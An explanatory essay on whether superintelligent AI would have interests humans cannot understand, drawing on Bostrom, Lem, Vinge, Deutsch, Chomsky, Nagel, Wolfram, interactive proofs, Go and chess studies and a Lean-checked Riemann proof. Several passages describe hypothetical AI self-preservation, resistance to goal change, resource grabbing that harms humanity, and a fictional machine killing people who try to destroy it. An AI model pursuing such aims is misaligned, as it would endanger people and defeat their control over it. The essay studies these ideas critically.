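# Would superintelligent AI have interests humans cannot understand, and what place would that leave for people?

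## What is being claimed, and where does the idea come from?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking, from mathematics to social skill. Nobody has built one, but writers have speculated about them for decades. They have often expected that a superintelligence would care about things we cannot understand, much as people care about pensions and string quartets and cats do not. People who share this expectation disagree about what would follow. Some think the machines would lose interest in humanity and leave it in peace. Others think they would use up the resources humanity lives on, without malice and perhaps without paying much attention. Still others expect that humans would keep a place as workers, owners, wards or neighbours.

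### Three claims

The idea combines three claims. The first is that a superintelligence would have interests people cannot understand, where "interests" means what it wants and spends its time on. The second is that it would therefore ignore humanity or consume it. The third is that people could still find a niche, a way of living that they can sustain among more capable agents, with the resources and protection it requires.

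The "therefore" in the second claim needs its own argument. A machine might look after people even if nobody understood its interests, and it might destroy everyone in pursuing an interest that a child could understand. It could also ignore people and still consume what they depend on, just as a builder who gives no thought to the hedgehogs under a hedge may still remove the hedge.

The third claim is only loosely tied to the other two. Whether people keep a niche depends on whether they have land, food, energy and someone willing to protect them. A superintelligent AI could threaten these or leave them alone for reasons that have little to do with how well people understand it.

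### Goals and means

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with something else. If a woman takes a train across the country to hear her daughter sing, hearing her daughter is the final goal and buying the train ticket is an instrumental one. For an AI, the usual examples of instrumental goals are getting energy and computing power.

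The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, sets out two theses about goals that recur throughout the debate. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether an agent with a strange goal would count as wise, or as rational in some richer sense. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they intended.

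The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. This thesis and the orthogonality thesis have different implications for whether humans could understand such agents. The orthogonality thesis allows their final goals to be arbitrarily strange, but instrumental convergence, if true, would make much of their behaviour fairly familiar.

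### Four senses of "incomprehensible"

The word "incomprehensible" covers at least four different situations.

An agent is *unpredictable in detail* when we know its goal but not which steps it will take to reach it. For example, a taxi passenger in a strange city knows that the driver is going to the station but not which streets the driver will choose. Bostrom describes superintelligence similarly. He argues that we might predict that it would gather resources but not how, since it could think of plans that would never occur to us and might even use physics that nobody has discovered. He sees three ways to predict something about its aims: from the goals its designers managed to build in, from the human brain if someone made the machine by copying one, and from the means that almost any goal would require.

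Other things are *too much to follow*. A person could understand each step, but there are too many steps, or they come too fast, for anyone to follow them all in a lifetime. For example, a clerk could explain any one of the payments that pass through a large bank in a day, but could not go through them all.

Something is *beyond human concepts* when no amount of time or teaching would let an unaltered human grasp it. An everyday example has to come from another species. A dog can hear its owners argue about their mortgage and may well notice that they are upset, but no amount of training will teach it what an interest rate is. The definition is limited to unaltered humans because a person with a rebuilt brain might grasp what the rest of us cannot.

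Finally, a goal can be *clear but alien*, meaning that it is easy to state and understand but pointless by human standards. Imagine a neighbour who spends every evening copying out an old telephone directory, wants nothing from it and hopes to go on until he dies. We know what he is doing but can't see why anyone would bother.

These situations call for different responses. A passenger who cannot predict the route can wait and see where the taxi ends up. An auditor who cannot read every payment can sample them or get a machine to summarise them. Neither waiting nor help would let the dog understand. We already understand the neighbour's aim but don't sympathise with it. The first two senses mostly describe what an agent does, the fourth describes what it wants, and the third, being beyond human concepts, could apply to either. The claim that a superintelligence would have interests we could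 never understand requires the third sense, which is much the hardest of the four to establish.

The most famous example in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference article on the thought experiment, Bostrom first described it in 2003, and the goal serves as an illustration because it is unlikely to come about and carries little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The machine destroys humanity as a side effect, by consuming resources that people need to survive. Bostrom's other examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever, and he calls such goals "bizarre by our lights". Anyone can understand these goals, and each fits into a short sentence, though the maximiser's factories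 and stratagems might baffle us. The maximiser is therefore an example of a clear but alien goal, and it does not establish the first claim, that a superintelligent AI would have interests humans cannot understand. If it supports the second claim, it does so without relying on the first.

### Lem's silent machines

"Golem XIV", a long story by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, is an early and unusually detailed source for the idea that a machine could have interests people really cannot understand. It appears in *Imaginary Magnitude*, a collection built around books that do not exist, and the essay *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* dates it to 1973. In the story, the United States spends $276 billion on a line of computers that are supposed to plan its wars. Golem XIV, the last of its series, responds to the yearly plans for nuclear attack by lecturing the assembled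 experts, telling them that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's place in the world. It does not change its position when they threaten to dismantle it. A still more powerful machine, Honest Annie, goes through nine months of education and then stops answering anyone. The Pentagon lends both to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Golem spends some years lecturing on evolution, on human beings and on itself. In *Instructions*, the story's mock rules for first-time visitors, Lem describes the machine's intentions as "largely unknown to us" and warns that it may end a session without explanation.

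Lem describes two kinds of incomprehension. In the first, there is too much to follow. A mock encyclopaedia in the same book contains a sentence of Golem's that would take about 135 years to say in a human language. The fictional scholars grant that a translation exists in principle, but a life is too short for it. Coining new words, as "drive-in" replaces a whole description of a business that serves people in their cars, would not help, because you would have to sit through the 135 years to understand what the new words meant. This makes the first kind nearly as hopeless as the second, in which the idea is beyond human concepts. The neighbouring entry gives an example of the second kind, a paradox of Golem's that cannot be expressed in any human language or mathematical notation. Golem itself illustrates this kind when it tells its audience that a chimpanzee can know a man as a runner,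 an eater or a juggler, but never as a priest or a mathematician.

The machines turn to higher things, and one night they both fall silent for good, but the story suggests that their indifference to people can be dangerous. Irving Creve, the fictional scientist who introduces Golem's lectures, writes that humanity is in no danger of a takeover because Golem does not care about power. His colleague Richard Popp, who writes the afterword, tells of a group that tries to blow the machines up. The brakes of their truck jam, then a radio fails, then people fall ill and suffer burns, and finally four of the plotters die in an explosion. Popp suspects Honest Annie, though he admits that his evidence is circumstantial. He thinks she treats people as a man at his desk treats flies, ignoring them until they keep disturbing him and then swatting them without a thought for their motives.

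Lem also gives Annie's detachment a material basis. She produces her own energy by thinking, whereas Golem still lives, as it says, on the human electricity account. Golem explains that much more advanced minds would need an ocean to cool them, or would turn the continents to lava, and so would have to leave the Earth. Golem's own restraint has a different basis, since it regards force as a senseless way of improving people. People in the story are safe, so far as they are, because one machine sees no point in coercion and the other needs nothing that people have, not because the machines' thoughts are obscure, so a reader who doubts either condition has no reason to find the story reassuring.

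The story is fiction, and Lem did not agree with everything Golem says. In *Lem's opinion*, he explained that he shared much of Golem's view of humanity as an accident, but not its dismissal of human emotion as redundant. From writing the lectures, he took the idea that a brain can exist without a personality. Golem has no personality, so the story is about more than an aloof genius. Curiosity is the only trait Creve can find that Golem shares with people.

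### Vinge's opaque wall

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the arrival of such intelligence the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, because their attempts to extrapolate kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

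Such a wall is a limit on forecasting. It could exist even if the people who lived through later events understood them all, so on its own it supports at most the first sense of incomprehensible, and perhaps not even that, since we might not know what the new agents wanted. Vinge later presents a stronger idea, which depends on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind.

"Weak superhumanity" is Vinge's term for a human-like mind running very fast. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. "Strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind. To show the difference, Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at enormous speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allows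 that rewiring the dog might change the answer. He thinks most speculation relies on the weak version, while the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong one.

Vinge's distinction is a good one, and it matches the distinction between what is too much for humans to follow and what is beyond human concepts. But his dog example is weak evidence that anything is beyond human concepts, because a gap between dogs and people doesn't show that there is a similar gap above people. Someone who thinks humans already crossed the decisive threshold with language and mathematics can accept everything Vinge says about dogs and still reject the second gap. Vinge himself says that he has only analogies to offer for what comes after the Singularity, and that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

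On the second claim, Vinge is more cautious than his reputation might suggest, and he does not assume that interests we cannot understand must be hostile. He calls the physical extinction of humanity "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening, given the various ways people treat animals. But he also imagines a willing servant with a thousand times our abilities, which could grant our every safe wish and keep 99.9 per cent of its time for itself. We would live among benevolent gods in a universe we never really understood. He doubts that anyone could build such servants safely, because rules strict enough to contain them would also make them less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

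Vinge writes that the new world would have plenty of niches for minds of roughly human ability, but he means machine minds that would be components of larger intelligences, some of them doing only signal processing. For unaltered people, the best he hopes for is benign treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being masters. The only principle he can find to support that hope is the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he credits to the British mathematician I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge calls the rule wonderful but concedes that most of his friends don't believe in it because its payoff is so hard to spell out. He could not find the source of the rule and asked for help locating it.

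Some people who build AI have since voiced the same expectation. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has compared humans beside such machines to ants, expects AI to develop in a way "where humans won't be able to follow". His reason is that AIs will spread through the solar system and then the galaxy, so "follow" here refers at least partly to travel rather than understanding.

### Where things stand at the end of 2026

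December 2026 falls inside Vinge's window, and there is still no superintelligence. The strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Their abilities remain uneven, and they do much better where a computer can check the result than in open-ended research. What a superintelligence would want, and what it would do about people, are therefore still hypothetical questions. But researchers can already study how people cope with machines that outdo them at particular tasks, and what today's models do when nobody gives them a task.

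## Could anything be beyond human understanding in principle?

A superintelligence could have interests that people could never understand only if some ideas are beyond human concepts altogether. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the quantum theory of computation, thinks none are. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can understand anything any mind could. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Colin McGinn and Thomas Nagel think human understanding has limits, though each identifies different ones.

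### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch's argument has one part about hardware and another about concepts. The hardware part goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads a symbol on a paper tape, looks up what to do in a list of rules, writes a symbol and moves along one square. Turing based it on a human clerk working with pencil and paper. He proved that one such machine could do the work of any other if its tape held a description of the other machine. Ordinary computers can do this too, up to the limits of their memory, and so can a person with enough paper and time. As far as anyone knows, no computer of any kind could compute anything that this person could not.

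On this view, better hardware could give a superintelligence only more speed and memory than we have. In Sam Harris's interview *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch points out that people have been extending their speed and memory for thousands of years, with writing and later with computers. If an alien's idea took up a terabyte and a human brain could hold only a hundred gigabytes, he says, we could enlarge the brain.

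There may also be limits other than size. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If no amount of automation could make up for our disability, he writes, then Rees is making "just another claim that the world is not explicable". Deutsch thinks this amounts to believing in the supernatural, and that we might as well have kept the myth of Persephone as an explanation of the seasons. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he also rejects the idea that a mind might need a special organ for certain thoughts. He argues that such an organ would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device could do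 the same job by computing the same signals.

### From computing to understanding

A person who did one step of a program every second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to do a trillion steps. A modern graphics chip does that many in less than a second. So even if we can carry out any program on paper, almost everything a superintelligence did could still be too much for us to follow.

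A deeper difficulty is that people can carry out a computation without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. He follows the rules so well that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. A common reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, but even if it does, the man still doesn't.

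One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* applies this to a remark of Einstein's that Deutsch likes to quote, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Einstein's pencil helped because the important results ended up back in his head, where he could reason with them. The same participant suggests that a kindergarten child could learn every operation of Boolean logic and have no idea what any of it was for.

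One of Deutsch's defenders in the discussion objects that he never equates computing with understanding. This is fair, and it is why he needs the part about concepts. But his argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that something only other minds could explain would be supernatural, and that claim is weak. Quantum theory isn't supernatural, even though no chimpanzee can understand it. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, have crossed the decisive threshold, but Rees disputes that there is only one. Deutsch writes that other levels of universality are conceivable, but that he knows of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumes there are none.

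Harris finds it suspicious that humans should have "just barely crossed the finish line into infinity". He asks what would have happened if a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100 and nobody since had exceeded it. Presumably no one would have understood Turing. Deutsch replies that people lived in a similar situation for almost all of human existence, with the capacity for science but no culture that used it. This is probably his best evidence, since brains that evolved for foraging turned out to be capable of general relativity. It shows that humans can understand a surprising amount, but it doesn't show that they can understand everything.

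Patel raises a similar objection. He cites a survey that put more than a fifth of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether those adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says they lack the right knowledge and motivation, not the hardware, like an English speaker who would like to know Mandarin but will never do the work. When Patel brings up identical twins who grew up apart and have very similar IQs, Deutsch suggests that adults may be responding to some unidentified trait in the twins, which seems strained. Still, differences between people cannot show whether some things are beyond everyone, however much time they have.

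Deutsch's conclusion is also less sweeping than it sounds, because his remedies include brain implants. He even thinks that surgery on individual neurons could in principle turn a chimpanzee into a person. So one could agree with Deutsch about what our descendants might understand and still think that unaltered humans cannot understand some ideas.

### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he gives the example of rats, which cannot learn to run a maze whose turns depend on prime numbers. He argues that whatever gives a creature its abilities also limits what it can do. The genes that make us grow arms and legs also stop us growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should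 be different.

Chomsky replies to Deutsch that the search for better explanations may be infinite without being limitless, just as English contains infinitely many sentences but none of them is Greek. He is right that endless progress could leave permanent gaps. But his example does not answer the argument from universal computation, which is about what a mind can compute, not how many discoveries it can make. The comparison with bodies is also awkward for Chomsky, because people cannot grow wings but have built aeroplanes. He concedes that we can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using instruments, which rats do not build.

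In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. He imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule. So a creature may recognise a problem without being able to understand the answer. McGinn insists that the answer would still be natural, which is a good reply to Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism.

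McGinn's proposed human example is consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains it, but that we can never find out which. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. When we examine the brain, we find tissue and signals, and our theories to explain those only add more things of the same sort. McGinn admits that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

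In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry think McGinn confuses being unable to produce the true theory of something with being unable to grasp that theory intuitively once we have it. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to predict how particles behave, even if nobody can really picture a particle being in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's arguments show at most that a true theory of consciousness would baffle us, not that we could never write it down. They add that they have not shown that every true theory is within human reach.

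A historical example that Chomsky often uses fits their distinction well. Galileo and his successors considered something understood when they could describe it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, an idea Newton himself called "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could accept it. Chomsky thinks that physicists never overcame this difficulty and settled for understanding their theories instead of the world. Even if he is right, physicists can still predict eclipses. If people understood a superintelligence as well as they understand gravity, they could correctly describe what it wanted and plan around it, even if they found the want itself baffling.

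### The bat

Nagel gives the most persuasive example of something beyond human concepts in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Most bats perceive the world by listening to the echoes of their own shrieks, and there is presumably something it is like for a bat to do this. Imagining yourself hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in your mouth only tells you what it would be like for *you* to behave as a bat does. Nagel concludes that there are facts "beyond the reach of human concepts", and that we can know such facts exist without being able to state them. He says intelligent Martians would be equally unable to conceive of what it is like to be human, and would be wrong to infer that human experience has no particular character.

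In the preface to the new edition, Nagel says that science needs to expand beyond theories of an objective world that many observers share. He denies that science can never understand consciousness, a view people sometimes attribute to him.

The bat is a limited guide to a superintelligence's interests, because we can understand what a creature wants without knowing what its experiences feel like. We have no idea what echolocation feels like, but we know a good deal about what bats want, including how to build boxes they will roost in. If an AI had experiences, they might be as strange to us as a bat's, and its interests might be just as easy to provide for. The exception would be an AI that wanted a certain kind of experience for its own sake. People could know that it wanted the experience, as someone deaf from birth can know that a friend wants to hear music, but they wouldn't grasp what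 made it worth wanting. This is the clearest case of an interest at least partly beyond human concepts, but it requires the AI to be conscious and to have an experience as its final goal.

### Processes with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, gives a different reason to expect that AIs will baffle us. His central idea is "computational irreducibility". A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is, in effect, to go through all the steps.

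His standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change according to a fixed rule. Start with a row of white cells that has one black cell in the middle, and work out each new row from the row above. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell below copies the colour of the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise, the cell below takes the opposite colour to the left-hand neighbour. Wolfram calls this rule 30, and its first five rows look like this:

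```
· · · · ■ · · · ·
· · · ■ ■ ■ · · ·
· · ■ ■ · · ■ · ·
· ■ ■ · ■ ■ ■ ■ ·
■ ■ · · ■ · · · ■
```

A child could apply the rule, but the middle of the pattern looks random further down. The obvious way to find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row is to work out a million rows, and Wolfram thinks that no method does essentially better. No one has proved this for his example, but Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some computations have no large shortcuts.

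Wolfram adds that an irreducible process always has "pockets of reducibility", features that take little computation to predict. In rule 30, for example, the outermost cell on the left is black in every row. The cell just beyond the edge always has a white neighbour on its left and a black one on its right, and the rule turns such a cell black.

Irreducibility limits machines as well as people. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes a neural network that was trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton and then given new patterns to continue. It was usually right about simple patterns but only vaguely right about complicated ones. The network was small, with about 800,000 adjustable numbers, and a larger one might do better. But if the process is truly irreducible, even a superintelligence would have to run the steps to find the outcome. It could not fully predict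 the weather or, perhaps, its own future conduct.

### Living beside AIs as beside nature

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), Wolfram expects a "civilization of AIs" to run much of the world in ways we cannot readily understand. He compares living with it to living with nature. People cannot predict the weather far ahead, but they find the regularities that matter to them, such as the seasons, and build houses that keep out the rain. Wolfram thinks we would deal with AIs the same way, trying to arrange our lives so that the AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age did not fundamentally matter.

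One difficulty he sees with the comparison is that our ancestors evolved alongside nature for billions of years, which gave us senses and habits of mind suited to it, while we have had no such preparation for AIs. Another difficulty seems to me at least as serious. The weather has no goals, and a sea wall works partly because the sea isn't trying to get around it.

### Aims or only behaviour?

Irreducibility alone makes behaviour hard to predict without making the aims behind it hard to understand. Deutsch gave Harris the example of scientists who would open a bottle of champagne if they discovered life on another planet. Nobody can predict when they will open it, because that depends on whether there is any such life to find, but their reason for wanting champagne is easy to understand.

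An aim is a kind of pocket of reducibility because it lets people predict an outcome without predicting the steps toward it, as a taxi passenger can predict where a ride will end without knowing the route. Wolfram argues that nobody can work out everything an AI will do from the rules it runs on, so inspecting those rules might not reveal its aims, and those aims might later change in ways that no one foresaw. But a hidden or unexpected aim could be easy to understand once somebody stated it.

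In *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (2016), Wolfram argues separately that goals come from a particular history, including a species' biology and culture, and not from computing power. A civilisation of AIs would develop its own history, and he sees no reason to think we could still describe its actions in terms of goals we recognise. To understand such minds fully, we might have to retrace every step that produced them. He compares our position to that of someone from a thousand years ago watching a person walk on a treadmill.

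The treadmill is not a very good example for him. A medieval farmer would find it absurd at first, but a few sentences about people who sit all day and get ill would probably explain it, without the farmer having to live through the intervening centuries. A machine's aims might need a much longer explanation, with each idea depending on many others. That would be too much for a person to follow, but the aims could still be expressed in human concepts.

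In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram notes that human languages have about 30,000 common words, while a neural network can contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no name. We can learn a concept without having a word for it, but working memory may be a firmer limit. Adults can hold only about five to seven items in mind at once, so an idea that required holding fifty together might be beyond any unaltered person. People get round this limit by grouping many items into one, as "big cats" covers lions and tigers. Nobody has shown whether they can always do this.

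### Checking a claim without grasping it

People who cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning may still be able to check some of its conclusions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the socks were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the man has excellent reason to believe that the socks differ, even though he still can't see the difference.

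Computer scientists call this kind of questioning an interactive proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The prover can have unlimited computing power. The checker can do only a modest amount of work, but it can choose its questions at random. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such a checker can verify the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. ("Modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) One such question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in a very large game of Hex.

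Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Take a polynomial, a formula that uses only addition and multiplication, with 100 variables. The prover claims to know the total of its values over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. There are about 10^30 ways, far too many for the checker to add up, so the two proceed as follows:

1. The checker asks for the total with the first variable left open. This is a short polynomial in one unknown.
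2. The checker puts in 0, then 1, and adds the two results, which should give the claimed total. If the claimed total is false, any short polynomial that passes this test must be false too.
3. The checker puts a random number in place of the first variable and asks the prover to defend the resulting value, using the second variable in the same way.
4. After 100 rounds no variables remain, and the checker works out the original polynomial once, at the random numbers, to see whether the last value is right.

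Cheating fails because two different short polynomials agree at only a few points. At a random point, a false polynomial almost always gives a false value, which the prover must defend in the next round. If each short polynomial is at most a cubic and the checker picks from a trillion numbers, the probability that the checker will accept a false claim is at most three in ten billion.

The checker ends up almost certain of the total but with no idea why it has that value. Some interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and her colleagues called "zero-knowledge", reveal only that the claim is true, and formal proofs checked by a computer can also bring certainty without much insight. All these methods need a precise claim, such as "this position is a win". "This plan would be good for people" is not precise enough, and turning it into mathematics would require someone to understand both the plan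 and what is good for people.

### Which kinds of incomprehensibility do the arguments support?

Irreducibility strongly supports the idea that a superintelligence would be unpredictable in detail. It also supports the idea that there would be too much to follow, since a full account of why something happened might be as long as the process itself. Deutsch can accept both. He argues against the third sense, beyond human concepts, and his argument makes it less plausible for people who can extend their brains than for people who cannot.

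Chomsky and McGinn give reasons to expect that some things are beyond human concepts, but neither offers an uncontested example. Nagel's bat is a better example, but it concerns what a creature experiences. It would be relevant to a machine's aims only if the machine wanted experiences that people cannot have. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction allows for aims that are clear but alien, which people could describe correctly without ever seeing their appeal. Interactive proofs let people rely on some answers whose derivation is unpredictable, too long or even beyond their concepts, as long as they can understand the question. These proofs are not evidence that anything is beyond human understanding in any of the four senses.

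## How well do people follow machines that already outdo them?

People may understand less in practice than they could in principle. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Researchers have measured what players learned from such programs, and mathematicians have begun trying to learn from proofs that AI models produced in 2026.

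### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, so it might have found ideas that people had missed in centuries of play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a weighted sum of those numbers, where a high score means the concept is strongly present. AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves, so they could compare the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected. They searched for weights that gave the chosen line the higher score while using as few of the numbers as possible.

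This produces many candidate concepts, and most are useless for teaching. The researchers kept a concept only if it fitted positions from AlphaZero's own games better than positions from human games, which suggested that people did not already have it. They also tested whether the concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version chose the stronger version's moves more often in positions it had not seen.

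Four top grandmasters then each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player had only twelve or sixteen positions per round, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra correct answer.

If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve about one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain may have come from warming up. Still, a few good cases are enough to show that people can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered for itself, and the study is decent evidence of that. It cannot show how much they could learn. Schut and colleagues conclude that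 AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but they had already excluded every concept that their student program failed to learn, and a grandmaster might have failed to learn those too.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and within a couple of years professionals could run similar programs at home. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

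To judge a professional's move, the researchers had a superhuman program estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have made. If the professional's move left a 47 per cent chance and the program's would have left 50 per cent, the professional had lost three percentage points. A smaller loss meant a better decision. For these comparisons, the program generated 58 billion game patterns that never occurred.

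The quality of play hardly changed from 1950 to 2015, when the median for each year stayed within about 0.2 of zero on the researchers' index. From 2018 to 2021 the median exceeded 0.7, a rise several times larger than any earlier fluctuation. It is hard to think of another cause that would have arisen at that time, though a historical comparison cannot rule one out.

Professional players certainly copied some of the machine's moves. They took up an early invasion of the corner that teachers had long discouraged, because the programs kept playing it. But Shin and colleagues also found that the share of games containing a move never seen in earlier records rose from about 63 per cent in 2015 to 88 per cent in 2018, and that the new moves had become better on average. They suggest that the programs freed players from tradition and encouraged them to explore. That is plausible, but a move that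 a professional memorised from a program at home would also count as new the first time it appeared in a recorded game, so the figures cannot fully separate exploration from copying.

The earlier paper *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) adds that players seem to improve when they can see a program's reasoning and not just its moves. In Go, that reasoning is a display of the moves the program evaluated, the replies it predicted and its estimate of who was winning. A player can try a different reply and see how the estimate changes. The display doesn't explain anything in words, but professionals found they could learn from it.

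### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to any given number. Up to a trillion, the true count is 37,607,912,018, and the formula overshoots it by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which for a trillion is a million. Riemann traced the error to the points where a certain function equals zero. Each zero adds a wave to the error. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one particular line, which would keep the waves small enough.

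On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a large family of similar functions, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He published only code, without an ordinary paper, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The code came to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

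Other people confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which volunteers maintain. Dozens of people then compiled the proof's code without errors. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the library's statement. Several independently written checkers also went through every step. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

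People only had to understand the statement of the hypothesis, which is short, and trust the checkers. As with interactive proofs, they could be sure of an answer without following the argument for it.

### How much of it do mathematicians understand?

Mathematicians know the outline of the proof. The online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate followed by two steps that specialists understand well. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so if some zero lay off the line, one of the pair would lie to the right of it, and its wave would grow faster than the square root. The hard estimate limits a combination of such errors to only slightly above the square root over certain very distant stretches of numbers. The wave would have to exceed that limit somewhere in those stretches, which the estimate rules out, so no zero lies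 off the line.

The estimate is the difficult part. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, in which Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov relied on functions that vanish many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed to imitate the effect with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links, so primes up to a million would need about a thousand operations. Alpöge expected that single suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

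A specialist can therefore state the central idea in a sentence or two without knowing why the estimate holds. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and reduced the hard estimate to thirteen statements in classical language, none of them fully proved. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long championed Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

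The Clay Mathematics Institute has called the proof historic but is withholding its million-dollar prize. Its rules also require mathematicians to understand a proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument is not a proof unless people can share it and gain insight from it. This is partly a dispute about a word, because refusing to call the argument a proof gives no one a reason to doubt the theorem. But they are right that mathematicians wanted more than the answer. Most already believed the hypothesis and hoped that a proof would teach them something.

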